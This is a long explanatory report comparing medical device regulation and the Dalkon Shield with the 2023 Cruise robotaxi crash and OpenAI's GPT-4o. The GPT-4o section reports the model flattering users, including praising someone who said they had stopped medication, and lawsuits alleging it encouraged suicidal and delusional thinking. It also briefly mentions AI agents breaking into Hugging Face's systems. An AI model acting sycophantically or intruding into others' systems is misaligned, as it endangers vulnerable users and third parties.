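The section gave the FDA less power over the devices themselves. After a hearing, the agency could order a company to submit a plan to repair or replace a device or refund its price. The FDA first had to find reasonable grounds to believe that the design or manufacture fell short of the state of the art at the time, that careless use had not caused the danger, and that a warning would not be enough. The Act did not mention removing an implant. Congress added an explicit recall power in 1990, but the FDA still cannot use it to order a recall from individual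 patients, who receive a notice instead.

Women were still wearing Shields when the FDA gained the power to order a warning, but the agency did not use it for them in the years that followed. By O'Reilly's account, the FDA had used section 518 only once before September 1980, against a hair-growth product. That month it tried to use it again, against Rely, a highly absorbent tampon made by Procter & Gamble. In interviews with about 71 women who had had toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous bacterial illness, the CDC had found that Rely users seemed to be at greater risk than users of other brands.

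The FDA asked Procter & Gamble to sign a document headed as settling charges under section 518. O'Reilly pointed out that the agency had made no finding, held no hearing and issued no order. The company withdrew Rely voluntarily, and FDA inspectors later found that it had retrieved all the stock. A drug industry lawyer complained to O'Reilly that the company should have fought the agency in court.

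Procter & Gamble withdrew its Rely tampons based on a small telephone survey. According to O'Reilly, the company paid no punitive damages in the toxic shock cases, while juries ordered competitors that had kept selling tampons to pay about $80 million. O'Reilly is defending his former employer, and the competitors' cases may have differed in other ways. But the example counts against the legal advice Robins received in 1974, that withdrawing a product amounts to confessing liability.

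### Whether the Shield caused the law

Histories of the Act often give the Shield a major role in its passage. Suzanne Junod, an FDA historian, wrote in the *Food and Drug Law Journal* (2017) that hearings on IUDs provided "the final nudge to enactment". Tarver (2026), the current head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that concerns about the Shield "spurred on" interest in legislation.

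Both also acknowledge that the effort began much earlier. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975, described it in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010). In 1962 President Kennedy proposed a bill that would have required approval for new devices as well as new drugs. Congress dealt with drugs first because it was responding to thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects. It promised to return to devices the next year but took 14 years to pass a device law.

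In 1969 President Nixon ordered the study that Theodore Cooper led. Cooper's group recommended three classes of device in September 1970, and a bill followed in the House of Representatives a month later. In November 1970, two months before national sales of the Shield began, an internal Robins memo quoted by the Supreme Court of Kansas recommended long-term studies. The company had little publishable data for its marketing, and it would need information to present when "expected medical device legislation" took effect. The law cannot have been a response to injuries from the Shield, because Robins was already preparing for the law when it had barely begun to sell the device.

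The Senate's timetable is even stronger evidence. It passed a device bill on 1 February 1974, three months before Robins first wrote to doctors about septic abortions and almost five months before the suspension. The House did not finish its work that year, so the Senate had to start again. In January 1975 its health subcommittee held a hearing on the Shield. The hearing may have made senators more determined, but the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare then recommended a bill identical to the one the Senate had already passed, according to its report, *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975).

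IUDs in general had been part of the argument from the start. Cooper's group searched the medical literature and found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal. IUDs accounted for 8,000 of the injuries but only 10 of the deaths, while heart valves accounted for 512 deaths. In 1973 Russel Thomsen, the army obstetrician who had urged Robins to withdraw the Shield, told senators that he could bend a paper clip into an IUD and insert it without informing the FDA or even telling his patients that nobody had tested it. (The committee's report spells his name Thompson.)

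O'Reilly gives heart pacemakers more credit than the Dalkon Shield for moving the House to act. Some General Electric pacemakers failed in 1973, killing patients in Florida, and critics alleged that the company had known of the risk and given too little warning. Paul Rogers, who chaired the House health subcommittee, represented a Florida district with many retired people. O'Reilly joined the negotiations only in 1975 and did not see the earlier stages firsthand, but concern for his own voters is a plausible reason for Rogers to have acted. Public Citizen's witnesses named both products when they appeared before Rogers in July 1975. Their *Testimony of Sidney M. Wolfe and Anita Johnson* (1975) compared the government's control over devices with its control over drugs in 1906.

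The Shield showed clearly what the old law allowed. The FDA reviewed IUDs that released copper or hormones as drugs, but it treated plastic ones like the Shield as devices, which the government did not review. Every witness at the January 1975 hearing, including the FDA's commissioner, testified that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness. That is plausible if the Shield had needed full approval, but less so if it had passed as equivalent to an older IUD. The scandal probably led to the law passing sooner, but others had settled its main features before most people had heard of the Shield.

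### Reports that never reached the FDA

The Act allowed the FDA to write reporting rules for manufacturers, importers and distributors, provided that these were not "unduly burdensome", but it did not itself require anyone to report an injury. Seven years later, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA still had no comprehensive system for collecting and analysing information about device problems. The 1984 rule required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again.

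The GAO then measured how many device problems the FDA had been missing. For *Medical Devices* (1986), it asked a nationally representative sample of hospitals about their most significant problems with ten kinds of device during 1984, before the rule took effect. Hospital staff described well over a thousand problems. About 9% had injured someone and 37% could have caused serious injury or death, but 99% never reached the FDA.

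Most of the information was lost before any manufacturer could pass it on. Hospitals reported only half of the problems to anyone outside, and fewer than half of those that injured a patient. They made 83% of these reports by word of mouth. Slightly more than half of the staff surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting programme. The auditors accepted that the agency might not need to know about every fault, but considered a 99% loss too high for any warning system. They expected the new rule to help only slightly, because manufacturers could not report problems that hospitals had not told them about.

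Later audits found that manufacturers also withheld or overlooked information they had. The GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) found that in each year from 1985, only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and the auditors could not measure compliance accurately. The GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor* describes a clearer failure. Between 1983 and 1989, the maker of a monitor that sounds an alarm when a sleeper stops breathing received at least 70 complaints linking it to deaths, and did not report them as fully as the rule required. The FDA inspected the company eight times in roughly the same period but took four years to notice the incomplete reporting.

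Recalls are another way to test whether the reporting duty works, because a dangerous fault should produce reports before the company recalls the device. In the GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases*, almost half of the most serious recalls had no associated injury or malfunction report.

Fear of lawsuits discouraged candour in reports to the FDA, as it had at Robins. O'Reilly, who signed Procter & Gamble's reports, recalls a form that made the sender choose between "user error" and "product problem". He writes that no prudent company would tick "product problem", because a claimant could use it as an admission. He suspects that the FDA often received two reports of the same event, in which the manufacturer and the hospital blamed each other.

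### The 1990 extension to hospitals

Congress tried to close the gap with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which required hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics to report. By 1996, the main duties were as follows.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
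| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturers | Events that need remedial action | FDA | 5 working days |

Even if everyone met the deadlines, the FDA might not learn of a serious injury for about six weeks, because the hospital reported it to the manufacturer first.

The 1990 Act addressed the new reporters' fear of lawsuits. Nobody could use a hospital's or doctor's report as evidence in a private lawsuit unless the sender knew it was false. Manufacturers' reports received no such protection. When the FDA later required company executives to certify each year that they had reported everything, the industry objected that this might expose them to liability, and the agency agreed to revise the requirement.

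The Act also excluded doctors' offices, where many women have an IUD fitted. Had these rules applied in 1973, a hospital treating a septic abortion would have had to report it, but Thad Earl, who saw his cases in private practice, might not have. Another provision required manufacturers to track certain permanent implants so they could find patients if something went wrong.

Reports then increased faster than the FDA could read them. The GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers sent almost four times as many reports in 1991–1994 as in the previous four years. The FDA prioritized deaths and serious injuries, and left nearly 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for almost two years. This was a reasonable choice for an overloaded office, but malfunction reports are the most likely to arrive before anybody is hurt.

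Between 1992 and 1995, hospitals failed to report about 5,000 deaths to the FDA, which learned of them from manufacturers instead. The agency was partly to blame, since it did not publish its final rules for hospitals until December 1995, four years late. It also kept no record of how long it took to act on serious problems, so nobody could tell whether the extra reports had made patients safer.

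Earl's 1972 letter to Robins had shown that a timely warning can be useless. Even under a legal duty to report injuries, his cases would have helped patients only if someone at Robins had recognised them as reportable and someone at the FDA had read them.

### Late reports today

The FDA now receives far more reports, and many still arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers submitted between September 2019 and December 2022. The reports included 13,587 deaths and 1.55 million injuries. Manufacturers missed the 30-day deadline for 13.6% of the reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. They took more than 180 days to file 9.1%, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events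 Reported Late* (2025). That is about 400,000 reports at least five months overdue.

Nearly a third of reports were either late or had missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Some coverage, such as TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*, overstated the problem by describing them all as late. Some of the reports without valid dates were probably late too, but nobody can check. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, so the FDA could reduce the delays considerably by pursuing a few companies.

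Stricter deadlines would not help with injuries that nobody reports, and a study of submitted reports cannot count them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm or a problem involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap, because results varied widely between surveys and the two percentages come from partly different groups. Reporting may be even harder for devices that use AI, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether the FDA's database captures their particular faults.

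The BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) says that an editorial published with the study by Everhart and colleagues called for "active surveillance", in which researchers look for harm in routine health records instead of waiting for reports. The Women's Health Study, the best evidence against the Shield, also did not depend on doctors suspecting the device, but its figures for individual IUDs took five years to appear.

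## The Cruise robotaxi recall of 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), operated the taxi. A month later, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems, whereas Robins recalled the Shield ten years after it stopped selling it. Cruise still lost its California permits and most of its senior managers, largely because of what it left out of its account of the crash.

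The fullest account is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients included Cruise and GM, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and published Exponent's review with some passages blacked out.

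### The collision and the software error

The woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against a red signal at about 9:29 p.m. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the next lane. The Cruise car hit her 0.78 seconds after she landed, and the Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car could have missed the pedestrian only if it had started braking the moment she landed, but it started about half a second later. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Braking sooner might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent's engineers did not calculate by how much.

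The car then responded worse than an alert human driver would have. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian and to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. The woman was lying in front of the car, mostly hidden from the laser sensors that tracked objects. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision.

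A second error, in the car's digital map, then affected what the car did. The car was already in the outermost lane, where its rules allowed it to stop, but the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

The car finally stopped partly by luck. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. It stopped the car because it registered a fault when one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have travelled up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over.

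An AI system's mistakes are often hard to reproduce, but this car had recorded video, speed and sensor data. About six hours after the crash, a Cruise engineer worked out that the car had probably dragged the woman.

### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

The table follows the morning and afternoon of 3 October, using Quinn Emanuel's timeline.

| Time | Inside Cruise | What Cruise told others |
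|---|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Staff had only a 14-second video that ended before the dragging | They drafted a line for reporters saying the car stopped immediately after the impact |
| 3:45 a.m. | The engineer, Matthew Wood, posted his finding in a chat channel with 77 colleagues | Nothing new |
| 6:00 to 6:45 a.m. | More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting that discussed the dragging; senior leaders then chose not to correct the public statement | Staff kept giving reporters the inaccurate line into the afternoon |
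| 10:30 a.m. | Notes for the meeting called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly" | The federal car safety regulator saw a faulty video transmission and heard nothing about the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Some of those attending knew about the dragging | The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) heard nothing about it either |
| About 12:30 p.m. | Engineers showed managers a chart of the car's second movement | A telephone briefing to the state's utilities commission omitted it |
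| 1:40 p.m. | | Cruise sent the federal regulator the full 45-second video |
| 2:37 p.m. | | Its written report to the same regulator omitted the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | | City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video, asked about the movement, and got a straight answer |

Cruise had a legitimate grievance that night, because early news stories blamed its car and did not mention the Nissan. Executives wrote that they were "under siege" and focused on showing that a human driver had caused the crash. That was true of the first impact, but it did not explain the dragging. When the full video arrived, the head of communications argued that Cruise did not have to share anything with the press, and leaders worried that a correction would start another round of stories.

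Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and wait for questions. Wood played the video from home over a poor connection, and his colleagues did not describe what the regulators might have missed. DMV officials later maintained that they had not seen the dragging. Most of the Cruise employees present believed Wood had played the full video, but an examination of his computer could not establish whether he had. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have told the officials about the dragging in words. One employee recalled hearing that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" after the meeting.

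Cruise's first written report left out the dragging, which a bad internet connection cannot explain. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging wrote the first draft and sent it to two company lawyers who did know, but nobody discussed adding it. In its ten-day update, Cruise said there was nothing new. It described the car's movement in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

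The public learned of the dragging from Forbes rather than from Cruise. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise did not answer, and Forbes published the claim the next day. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, also not from Cruise. It asked for the full video on 10 October and received it on 13 October, after Cruise had first shown officials different footage.

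### Suspension and penalties

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about how other Cruise cars would respond to an injured pedestrian, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder for officials to judge the danger. Cruise could still test cars in California with a human safety driver. Vogt wrote publicly that day that the car had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet.

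Three penalties followed in 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, had opened its case on 1 December 2023 with a *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). Cruise first offered $75,000. On 20 June 2024 the commission approved a settlement of $112,500 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*). According to Claims Journal (2024), that was the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. The commission rejected the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for (SFist, 2024).

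The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), fined Cruise $1.5 million for the two incomplete reports. Officials signed NHTSA's *Consent Order* on 26 September 2024, and the agency announced it on 30 September (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise had to report regularly on its mileage, software changes and traffic violations for at least two years. Cruise also corrected four reports on earlier, less serious crashes.

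The third penalty was criminal. On 14 November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*). It signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The lawyers reasonably argued that a company hiding the dragging from the government was unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA the same afternoon. But the charge concerned the written report, and it required an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Because a company may admit a charge to avoid the risk of a trial, the agreement does not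 show what any individual was thinking, but it does weaken the claim that Cruise merely relied too heavily on a video.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing its internal investigation, sharing privileged documents and removing the employees responsible, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). By contrast, Robins's staff lawyer testified that his superiors had ordered him to destroy documents.

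The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, and SFist reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Both sums were small for a business that GM's chief executive had forecast could earn $50 billion in revenue by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

### Recalling software

Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country on 26 October 2023, two days after the California suspension. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) is dated 2 November, though NHTSA's record gives 7 November. According to the report, the recall covered 950 units of software released over the previous two years. Cruise rewrote its collision-detection software so that the car would stay where it was in the same circumstances. It sent the update over the air to its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones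 before they carried passengers again.

Cruise and GM owned every car, so they had no customers to trace. One team could correct all 950 cars remotely, whereas a doctor had to remove each Shield individually. The state's suspension and the company's pause had taken the cars off the road before the recall.

Cruise could have paused its cars much sooner. On the afternoon after the crash, its engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the evidence did not justify grounding it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case", a very rare event. The cars kept running for three more weeks.

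Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. The estimate supports Vogt's view of the immediate risk, but it is less reassuring for a company planning to expand, because a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have one to ten such collisions. Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles by October 2023, so at the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5% and 39%.

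Vogt left, along with much of the senior leadership, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. It restarted supervised driving in May 2024, and in August it recalled 1,194 units running software from before that restart (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. The crash cannot be the whole reason, since robotaxis were already expensive, but it kept Cruise's driverless service off the road for over a year while its main rival grew.

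### Whether other robotaxis suffered

Some people used the crash to argue against all robotaxis. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), issued on the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, repeated his call for the state to reverse the "unlimited expansion" of autonomous vehicles. The city had already opposed that expansion, and the crash gave it new evidence.

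Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its permits and grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025. It too had recalls. In February 2024 it recalled the software in 444 vehicles after two of them hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed. That June it recalled the software in 672 vehicles after one hit a telephone pole. It recalled 1,212 in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains, and more than 3,000 in December 2025 over cars that had passed stopped school buses. The recalls covered more vehicles each time mostly because the fleet was larger, and none of them stopped Waymo's growth.

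National surveys also show little sign that distrust of Cruise spread to self-driving vehicles in general. The motoring organisation AAA asks American drivers each year about riding in a self-driving vehicle. The share who said they were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the San Francisco crash. It was 66% in early 2024 and 61% a year later. The drop to 66% is too small to mean much, but a strong reaction to Cruise should have pushed the figure up. However, fear was already high and most respondents had probably never ridden in a robotaxi, so these surveys are a weak guide to what passengers thought.

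Use of intrauterine devices in the United States collapsed, and one explanation for the difference is that people could tell the robotaxi companies apart. Cruise and Waymo ran separate services under their own names, while Loretta Tetuan did not know which brand of device she was wearing. Waymo could also cite its own safety record. A study it published with the insurer Swiss Re in December 2024 covered 25 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, but the study did give figures for one company's cars. Figures for individual brands of intrauterine device did not appear until nine years after Robins suspended sales.

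Regulators made the distinction between Cruise and other robotaxi operators clearer. NHTSA had required each company to report its crashes since 2021, and the California DMV suspended Cruise within 22 days of the collision. In 1974, the FDA could neither order a recall of the Dalkon Shield nor require reports of injuries. The DMV's action may have reassured people that the remaining robotaxis had passed some check, though no survey has tested this.

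Waymo also kept offering rides, whereas other manufacturers withdrew their intrauterine devices. This may have helped limit public distrust, but Waymo may also have kept operating because distrust was already limited. Its parent company, Alphabet, might have reconsidered if passengers had stopped booking rides or juries had begun awarding large damages.

The most important difference between the Cruise and Dalkon Shield cases is probably the number of victims. The San Francisco crash seriously injured one woman, and Cruise settled with her, whereas the Shield led to about 195,000 claims. Waymo's growth therefore shows that a type of product can survive one badly handled injury, but not that it would survive thousands.

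## GPT-4o: an update reversed, lawsuits and a retirement

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. In August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its chatbot, but brought it back within days because users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. By then several families were suing the company over deaths they blamed on GPT-4o.

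### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. After the update of 25 April 2025, the model agreed with users far too readily. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

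The cause was probably a change in training. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

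The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial had much the same weakness as the training, because people who enjoy flattery will also approve of a model that flatters them. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance.

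Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the test results were good, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The testers' warning was much vaguer than the ones Robins received about the Shield's string. The testers were worried about tone and style, and nobody had told OpenAI that the model might endanger someone.

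The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback but did not mention the testers. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the explanation as "relatively thin". OpenAI published a second explanation on 2 May. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was delighted with it and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure.

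The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), disclosed the testers' doubts and the missing tests. It also admitted that the company had expected the change to be subtle and so had not announced the update. OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block future releases even when the measurements looked good.

OpenAI was far more candid about the update than Cruise had been about its crash. Candor was also easier for OpenAI, because users had already posted the embarrassing answers online and the company was not yet defending a lawsuit over a death.

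The rollback removed only the newest version of GPT-4o. Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents brought the first of the lawsuits, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents therefore blame an earlier version, and the rollback probably restored the one in use when he died.

### The claims against OpenAI

Raine, who was 16, had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleged that the chatbot became his "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI never stopped the dangerous conversations, although it could detect them and already blocked requests for copyrighted material. The parents claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. On the day they sued,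 OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs alleged OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If the allegation is true, the problem existed from the model's launch in 2024 and the April update only made it worse.

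In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in the first lawsuit to connect a chatbot with a homicide. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself that August. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025).

Other claimants survived, including a disabled man with bipolar disorder who sued in July 2026 over his suicide attempt, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

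The forensic psychiatrist Joe Pierre told Psychiatric Times (2026) that by the end of 2025 there were at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, another chatbot company. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI alone faced 33 lawsuits in one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Robins had faced 286 lawsuits about a year after suspending the Shield, so the litigation over ChatGPT is still small by comparison.

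### Causation and misuse

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025, arguing that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used the chatbot, that its terms forbade bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' complaint had already addressed part of this defence, alleging that ChatGPT itself told him he could get some of the information by presenting the request as fiction.

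Whether this was misuse depends partly on what OpenAI should have expected. A company can more easily blame a user for defeating a good safeguard than for getting past one that the company knew would weaken during a long conversation. The warnings in the chat help OpenAI only if the rest of the conversation did not undermine them.

Causation is harder to settle. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Users may differ from the general population, but a few dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises the risk. The same problem arose with the Shield and pelvic inflammatory disease.

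Unlike Shield users, the families have as evidence a written record of the product's responses to the person who died. Charbel Habib of Lebanon is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED's Nisa Khan, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. One of these words appears on the back of a painting Mathias left. This suggests that the conversations influenced his thinking. It cannot establish what he would have done without them, so a jury would also need evidence about the rest of his life.

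OpenAI relies on a different argument when a user has harmed someone else. A woman sued the company in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument weakens as a company monitors conversations more closely. A developer's lawyers might therefore want the company to monitor less, much as Robins had a legal reason not to test its string.

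### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the Californian lawsuits (California Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the steps before trial, such as the exchange of documents. The Raine family, whose case was the oldest, opposed coordination, which required the lawsuits to pause until the courts assigned a judge.

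The plaintiffs' request discussed eight lawsuits. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, relays the request's breakdown of them. Five concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involved minors, so better protection for children would not address most of these claims. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy organisation representing many of the plaintiffs, described the coordinated lawsuits as arising from GPT-4o, though some that joined later may concern other models.

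In July lawyers told the court that the number of lawsuits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. By early August Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). At the start of December the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

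A separate case over the Connecticut deaths is in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the state case continued. He thought the state case might not resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His procedural ruling did not address whether ChatGPT had contributed to the killing.

State governments have also sued. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states filed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main accusation is that OpenAI falsely claimed, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states also describe sycophancy as a way to keep people using the product. The eight states share outside lawyers and much of the text of their complaints, so the number of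 complaints is weaker evidence than it looks.

These governments may still have an easier case than the families. A state suing over false advertising can usually win without proving that the product caused a particular death. It can also use a company's own admissions, and the October complaints cite OpenAI's published account of a separate incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer could use the May 2025 account of the sycophantic update in the same way, since it records that OpenAI overrode its testers. Other developers may conclude that publishing such a detailed account is unwise.

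### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products and generally not to services or ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, because the book was a product but the information in it was not. The judges suggested that software might be different. A chatbot has features of both products and ideas, because it is software that a company designs and its output consists of words.

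The first important ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with fictional personalities. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the lawsuit to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

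Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech. Conway was not persuaded at that stage. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) But she dismissed Garcia's claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

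Conway declined to decide in the company's favour before hearing the evidence, and left open whether chatbot output is protected speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstated the decision by taking it to mean that such output is not protected. Courts in California do not have to follow Conway's reasoning, which no appeal court reviewed because the parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

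OpenAI argues in a San Francisco court that ChatGPT is a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove that the company was careless. That would be a serious setback, but OpenAI's admissions about its testing might help them prove carelessness.

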